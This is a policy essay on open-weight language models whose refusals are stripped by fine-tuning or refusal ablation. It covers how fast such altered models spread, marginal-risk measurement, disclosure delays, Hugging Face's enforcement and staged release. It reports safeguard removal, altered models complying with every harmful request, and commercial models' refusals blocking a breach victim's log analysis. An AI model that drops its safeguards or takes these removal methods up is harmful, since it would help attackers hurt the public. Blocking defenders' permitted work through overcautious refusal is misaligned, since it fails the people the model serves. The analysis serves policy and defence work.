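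Toner argues that training the best model gets more expensive each year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government can therefore control the most advanced models by watching a few huge computing clusters, but to keep a particular ability from terrorists it has to watch more and more people as the necessary equipment shrinks. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until anyone with enough land was a suspect because soil contains traces of it. She concludes that permanent restriction would be oppressive and ineffective, and that society should use the delay before an ability spreads to protect itself.

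The buffer starts with a clear forecast, which can come before the closed model is released. If a developer's tests show in October that its next model will have a dangerous ability, and an open-weight model has the same ability the following July, the buffer is nine months, even if the closed model comes out in January. Toner therefore wants better forecasts as well as a delay before open equivalents appear. She thought the buffer had already begun for help with making known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

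For computer security, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive software with the best available models and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, developing vaccines that work against many viruses and stockpiling protective equipment. She is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had earlier argued more generally for adaptation as a complement to limits on what models can do. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published a similar argument, that restricting access is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society.

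Four to ten months is long enough for some of these measures but far too short for others. A software company can fix a known flaw in days, but few hospitals could replace their computer systems in half a year, and new vaccines usually take much longer. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic, calls Delangue's argument overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

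Even a quick fix has to reach users before it protects them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. In such cases, delivering updates faster may be more useful than finding flaws sooner.

Toner says there may not be enough time to adapt if several dangerous abilities arrive within a few years or AI progress is very fast. She also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. Hobbyists could run the reasoning method GRPO on free hardware within 39 days of its becoming famous, so a similar method that improved hacking ability might leave defenders only weeks.

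### How much harm follows from removal?

Removing refusals adds no knowledge to a model, as defenders of open-weight models often point out, so data filtering can still protect a model that has lost its refusals. Refusal ablation can even make a model slightly worse or change its behavior on tasks it would never have refused. But this is reassuring mainly for weak models. If the original model has learned how to carry out an attack, its refusals may be the main thing preventing a user from getting help with one. Open-weight models gain knowledge and skill with each generation, so the same removal method exposes more each year. Altered models can also do harm by encouraging people. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at the counterterrorism center NCITE, told NPR that some of them respond to bomb plans with cheerful praise, which worries him more than the information they give.

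A related question is how much a model adds to what people could already do without it. The maker of the automated tool told NPR that AI is much like a search engine. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make the comparison more carefully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that researchers should measure marginal risk, the additional harm that open models make possible beyond closed models, web searches and other existing technology. To estimate it, a researcher has to identify a specific threat, assess how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and then look for evidence of what open models add and how hard the added risk would be to defend against. They found that most research on misuse had skipped some of these steps. In their own analysis, the marginal risk was low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for fake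 sexual images of real people.

Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but measurements of it can go out of date quickly. The hacking result is from 2024, before open-weight models could do anything like the attacks on Firefox. In a 2026 pilot test of 27 models, terrorism researchers compared the models' answers with web search results for the same requests. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information. Because 25 of the 27 models still had their ordinary safeguards, this is evidence about what models add to a web search rather than the effect of removing safeguards.

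The choice of baseline can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each new open-weight model makes an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the last one, every release looks nearly harmless compared with what was already available. After ten releases, the attack is 63% more likely to succeed than at the start. Comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the increase.

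Evidence about how people use altered models is still mostly anecdotal. The people NPR interviewed mentioned misuse as well as possible legitimate uses, such as security research and simulating terrorist attacks for the police. Download counts don't resolve the question, since Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a model. Home use leaves almost no trace, so a shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that misuse is rare.

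How much this uncertainty matters depends on the type of harm. Fraud and harassment become serious when many people commit them, and their victims can report them. If altered models were driving a large increase, police and banks would probably notice and could respond while it was happening. The number of people using the altered model is therefore a reasonable way to judge when the protective window for fraud ends. A biological attack might need only one capable user, and there may be no earlier, smaller cases to give a warning, so the date of the first working copy of the altered model matters more.

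## What could lengthen the window, and at what cost?

Delaying the publication of a method for removing a safeguard could lengthen the window by a few months if nobody else knows how to defeat that safeguard. Hosting sites can make altered models harder to find, but they can't stop the first one from appearing. Withholding a model's weights could lengthen the window the most, but only if other developers withhold the weights of comparable models, and it also keeps the model from everyone who would have used it well.

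### Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publishing research with harmful uses is more likely to help attackers in AI than in computer security. Publication gives attackers and defenders the same knowledge, so its effect depends on what each side already knew and how well it can use what is new. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. Defenders gain only if a fix exists and they can get it to everyone who needs it.

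Programmers can often fix a published software flaw within weeks, and many programs update themselves over the internet. Door locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system by hand. Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are similarly hard to counter because they exploit social habits. Criminals have already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop treating a familiar voice as proof of identity. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories.

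Shevlane and Dafoe point out that published weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model themselves. Safeguards on those weights are even harder to fix than locks, because a developer can't update copies on other people's computers. Learning about a method for removing the safeguards therefore helps the developer only with models it hasn't released yet.

The forum post on refusal ablation probably did little at first for developers or attackers. Developers already knew that people were fine-tuning refusals away, so they hardly needed the warning, and they still have no durable fix. Attackers could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, and the post gave them a way that took less compute. The method had a larger effect once other people made it easy to use.

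### How fast do attackers exploit software flaws?

Software has become a less reassuring comparison since 2020. According to figures from the security company Rapid7, 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026), while Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch (Poireault, 2026). Google's security consultancy Mandiant also provides estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), as does VulnCheck in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

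| What the figure measures | Period | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to exploitation (Mandiant) | 2025 | −7 days |
| Average time from disclosure to exploitation, serious flaws (Rapid7) | Third quarter of 2026 | 3 days |
| Median time from publication to a list of exploited flaws (VulnCheck) | First half of 2026 | 80 days |
| Median time to patch an exploited flaw (Moody's) | Two years to February 2026 | 87 days |
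| Median time to patch other flaws (Moody's) | Two years to February 2026 | 107 days |

Mandiant's figure is negative because attackers often exploit a flaw before any fix exists. The gap between 3 and 80 days is probably due to the companies counting different sets of flaws. Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws, 34 of which could be exploited without a login or any action by the victim. VulnCheck's list is much broader, with 884 additions in 2025. The exploitation times all leave out flaws that nobody attacked, just as lags taken from a library's release notes leave out methods the library never added.

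It isn't clear that attackers are getting steadily faster. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share of exploited flaws attackers used on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 28.96% in 2025. It then fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. But VulnCheck's median time to listing also fell, from 120 days to 80.

AI's role is also uncertain. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked described AI as part of an operation, and the company's head of intelligence says AI has greatly increased the discovery of flaws but not their exploitation. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

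Hobbyists had instructions for refusal ablation after 47 days, which is slow by these standards. But defenders can do less afterwards than they can about a software flaw. Organisations patch half of exploited software flaws within about three months, while a downloaded model stays as it is unless its user chooses to replace it. Shevlane and Dafoe's ranking therefore still holds for open-weight models, even though software fixes spread more slowly than their paper suggests.

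### Would a delay survive rediscovery?

In computer security, researchers often give a software maker about a month to prepare a fix before they tell the public. A month's notice of refusal ablation would have helped developers little, because they had no fix to prepare. Delaying publication makes more sense when an attack defeats a new kind of safeguard that developers are already using, because the safeguard continues to offer protection until the attack is public.

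The gain ends early if somebody else finds the method and publishes it. Suppose rediscovery is equally likely in any month and takes m months on average. A planned delay of D months then gains, on average,

m × (1 − e^(−D/m))

A planned six-month delay gains an average of 4.7 months if rediscovery usually takes a year, but only 2.6 months if it usually takes three months.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the best-known test of partial publication. In February 2019 OpenAI described the model but held back the weights of its larger versions, which it planned to release in stages. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, partly to show that a malicious group could do so too. Their success shows that skilled people can reproduce a method once they have read about it, but it is weaker evidence that they would have thought of it themselves. Shevlane and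 Dafoe expect that very few people outside AI research could have. Holding back the code for refusal ablation would probably have lengthened the window by a few weeks at most, since hobbyists were quick to write instructions, though holding back the idea might have lengthened it more.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that researchers may as well publish because another group will soon publish the same thing, and suggest asking instead what the whole field should decide. If all research groups wait, only outsiders can end the delay early, so m in the formula is larger. But one group that doesn't cooperate can end the delay for everyone. The delay would also have to cover informal posts, since the first widely read tutorial on refusal ablation came out before the preprint.

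Researchers also have little control over whether someone automates their method, which was the step that mattered most. People uploaded altered models much faster after the automated tool appeared, but its maker was not one of the method's inventors and had no reason to follow an academic norm. When researchers publish without code or tools, somebody else often builds them.

Secrecy does the most harm to defensive research. Outside researchers found tamper-resistant training much weaker than its inventors had reported. If their attacks had circulated only inside a few companies, developers might have relied on protections that didn't work. Independent researchers and small laboratories would lose the most, because large companies can share results privately.

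Publishing a defence can also help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, along with a system to detect its articles. When they discarded the articles the detector recognized, the rest were harder to detect until they trained the detector on many of those too. Developers can't retrain copies of a safeguarded model that people have already downloaded, so someone who practises on a published defence may keep the advantage.

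### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, which tracks the terms of online services. It also bans content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. The company can remove material or close accounts. Users can complain about a decision or take it to an outside dispute body, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

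An altered model doesn't clearly break these rules. Without refusals, it will help write malicious software, but it will also help with a crime novel or a question about drug doses. The policy depends on what the maker designed the model to do, and often the only evidence of that is the maker's own description, so a maker can avoid trouble by leaving out the word "attack".

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) makes consent a core value. Consent works well as a standard for fake sexual images, where a real person has not agreed to appear. It gives little guidance on a model whose refusals have been removed, because no particular person's consent is missing.

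In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported for the news site Transformer on how Hugging Face applies the policy. In early October the company had taken down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker openly advertised for offensive hacking. Other models from the same account stayed up, including another altered GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting some conditions. Models that other makers advertised for attacks also stayed up. One of those makers claimed to have tested a model by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

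One removal among thousands of altered models suggests that the company acts on individual cases rather than searching for them systematically. Its handling of sexual images suggests the same, although the rules there are much clearer. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes tools that plainly violated the site's policy. The watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked, and that only 3% of tools had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). A stricter rule on altered language models would therefore achieve little without more enforcement.

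Other hosts have different policies. GitHub restricts security material with both good and bad uses only in rare cases. It tries to keep those restrictions temporary, offers an appeal, and says it does not aim to delete copies permanently. This protects security researchers from losing their work by mistake, but victims are harmed when a tool used in attacks stays up.

### Would action against repackagers slow the spread?

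Repackaging altered models is a more promising target than producing them because a few accounts do most of the repackaging. Production is much less concentrated. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one altered model.

| Who made the copies | Copies of altered models | Share of all 8,164 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest account | 2,905 | 36% |
| Second largest | 936 | 11% |
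| Third largest | 364 | 4% |
| At least 1,008 others | 3,959 | 48% |

Together, the top three made 52% of the copies. Without them, the average number of copies per original would fall from 2.4 to 1.1, assuming nobody took over their work. One producer's 192 models average about nine copies each, and the rest average about two, so many lesser-known models probably have none.

But repackagers would be easy to replace. The largest account runs a partly automated system, and someone else could build another. Most people who want a popular model need only one working copy. Action on the Hub also wouldn't affect copies on other sites, including the registry behind the popular program that installs models with one command.

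The second largest account has disappeared from Hugging Face, which provides a partial test of removal. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account, but reports that copies of its models remain elsewhere. The case doesn't show whether removal reduced use of the models, because there are no figures on how many of the 936 survive, how many people still download them or whether other repackagers filled the gap.

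Models also moved when another site banned them. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai announced that it would no longer allow models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Civitai had given uploaders some time before the removal, which was fair to them but also gave everyone else time to make copies. The maker of the automated tool for refusal ablation told NPR that he is already preparing in case hosting sites ban altered models.

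Moving altered models to a less convenient site could still reduce their use. The developers in 10a Labs' study mostly chose whichever altered model was easiest to install, and some would presumably use an ordinary model if the altered one took an hour to find. In Stokel-Walker's report, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, similarly distinguishes between determined criminals removing safeguards themselves and someone offering the result to everyone. Action against repackagers would therefore be most useful against fraud and harassment, where the number of users matters, but would hardly affect a skilled attacker who needs only one copy.

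Much of the harm would fall on people with no interest in altered models. The third largest account has published more than 26,000 models and includes altered ones only incidentally. Closing it would remove thousands of ordinary copies that people with home computers rely on. Removing only the altered copies would avoid this, but Hugging Face would have to pay people to identify them and handle the complaints.

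### Staged access, testing and withholding

Staged access means giving a model to a limited group before everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it delayed the wider rollout of its Mythos model over fears of misuse, according to a Fortune item in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Defenders in the first group can look for flaws with a better model than attackers have. Volunteers who maintain widely used software may have to wait, even though their programs need the same protection.

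The developer of an open-weight model can stage its release only until it publishes the weights, and after that it can't return to an earlier stage if something goes wrong. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a service for 11 days before publishing the weights. That is long enough to fix an urgent flaw but much shorter than the 87 days it typically takes to patch an exploited flaw.

Testing a model with its safeguards removed can show a developer whether a delay is worthwhile, though the test itself gains no time. The International AI Safety Report recommends that developers assess a model's potential for harm before release, according to NPR. If a popular model loses its refusals within days, the altered version is the one to assess. Before it released gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested a version of the larger model that it had fine-tuned for dangerous work in biology and hacking, and concluded that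 this version stayed below its own threshold for high capability.

If a developer doesn't test a model before release, outsiders may test it too late. Anthropic examined GLM-5.3 in September 2026, when anyone could already download it. Anthropic found that the model produced a working attack on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request in a separate test. The model's developer could have run both tests before release.

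The developer pays for such tests. Removing refusals is cheap, but assessing dangerous skills requires specialists, who are harder for a small laboratory to afford. A good result can also become outdated, because a new technique may later elicit more capability from weights that the developer can't take back.

Withholding the weights altogether avoids that problem. If other developers keep releasing theirs, it delays the spread of hacking capabilities by roughly four to seven months, which is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Poireault reports that Moody's analysts regard restricted access to the best models as one of the main barriers to fully autonomous attacks, though probably a temporary one. Four months is longer than the median time to patch an exploited flaw, so the delay could help considerably at organisations that patch at an ordinary pace, but it would help less at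 the many that take longer.

A developer that withholds a model on its own gains less, because withholding works only until a rival releases an equally good one. The developer also gives up the users and reputation that an open release would bring, which is a strong reason not to go first. Hobbyists, academics and companies that can't send their data to an outside service would also be worse off.

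### Which rules reach open-weight models?

Legislators have begun to act against tools for making sexual images as well as the images themselves. By June 2026 Britain had passed a law against distributing tools that make such images without consent, but it was not yet in force, according to Transformer. The European Parliament has approved a similar ban as part of changes to the EU's AI Act. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* explains that the ban covers systems designed to make these images and those without reasonable safeguards against it. The safeguard requirement could matter for open-weight models, since a court might doubt that a safeguard is reasonable if any user can remove it in an afternoon.

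Rules for language models depend more on who developed the model and how capable it is. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, excuses openly licensed general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless it classes them as a systemic risk. Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework of November 2026 specifically addresses open-weight models but is voluntary. Neither does much about a volunteer who alters a downloaded copy, and a hosting site is often the only organisation that can act.

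Members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of altered models in April 2026, and one said afterwards that such software was available on "kind of the black market". The software is on two of the most widely used sites in software development, as NPR pointed out, so a law aimed at hidden markets would miss nearly all of it.

### The case for unrestricted models

Refusals can block people defending themselves. When an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company tried to use commercial models to analyse its logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports. Records of an attack are full of malicious commands, so safeguards may block a victim's requests as if they came from the attacker. The case is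 good evidence for open weights and more careful refusals, but weaker evidence for altered models, because nothing in the report suggests that anyone had altered GLM-5.2.

Other professionals may need a model that refuses nothing. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models can help catch criminals and study security flaws. Samuel Hunter of NCITE suggested that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Woodward, who worries about the free distribution of these models, also accepts that they are effective tools for investigating flaws.

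Developers could meet much of this need by giving verified users a less restricted model. Police forces and security companies are easy to identify, but an independent researcher might fail the check. A company in the middle of a breach may not want to wait for verification or send its passwords to an outside service.

Checked access still lets a few companies decide what everyone else may ask, because they choose who gets an exception. The maker of the automated tool told NPR that this control creates a "stifling intellectual climate", and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would make existing power structures permanent. This is probably the strongest argument for unrestricted models on subjects where people reasonably disagree, such as politics, sex or medical risk. It is much weaker for help with a biological weapon, where answering one person could lead to many deaths.

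A developer could concede most of the argument by making its model refuse fewer requests in general and filtering a few dangerous subjects out of the training data. Users would still have to accept the developer's choice of subjects and could not easily reverse it.

Stokel-Walker reports that Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the risks of altered models outweigh the benefits, partly because their makers lose control of them on release. The people who might be defrauded or harassed with such a model have no say in whether somebody uploads it. Andrew Arditi, whose research made refusal ablation possible, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". He would like people to be able to customise a model without removing almost all its limits. For downloadable models, that would require safeguards that survive some changes to the weights and permit others, which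 tamper-resistant training can't yet reliably provide.
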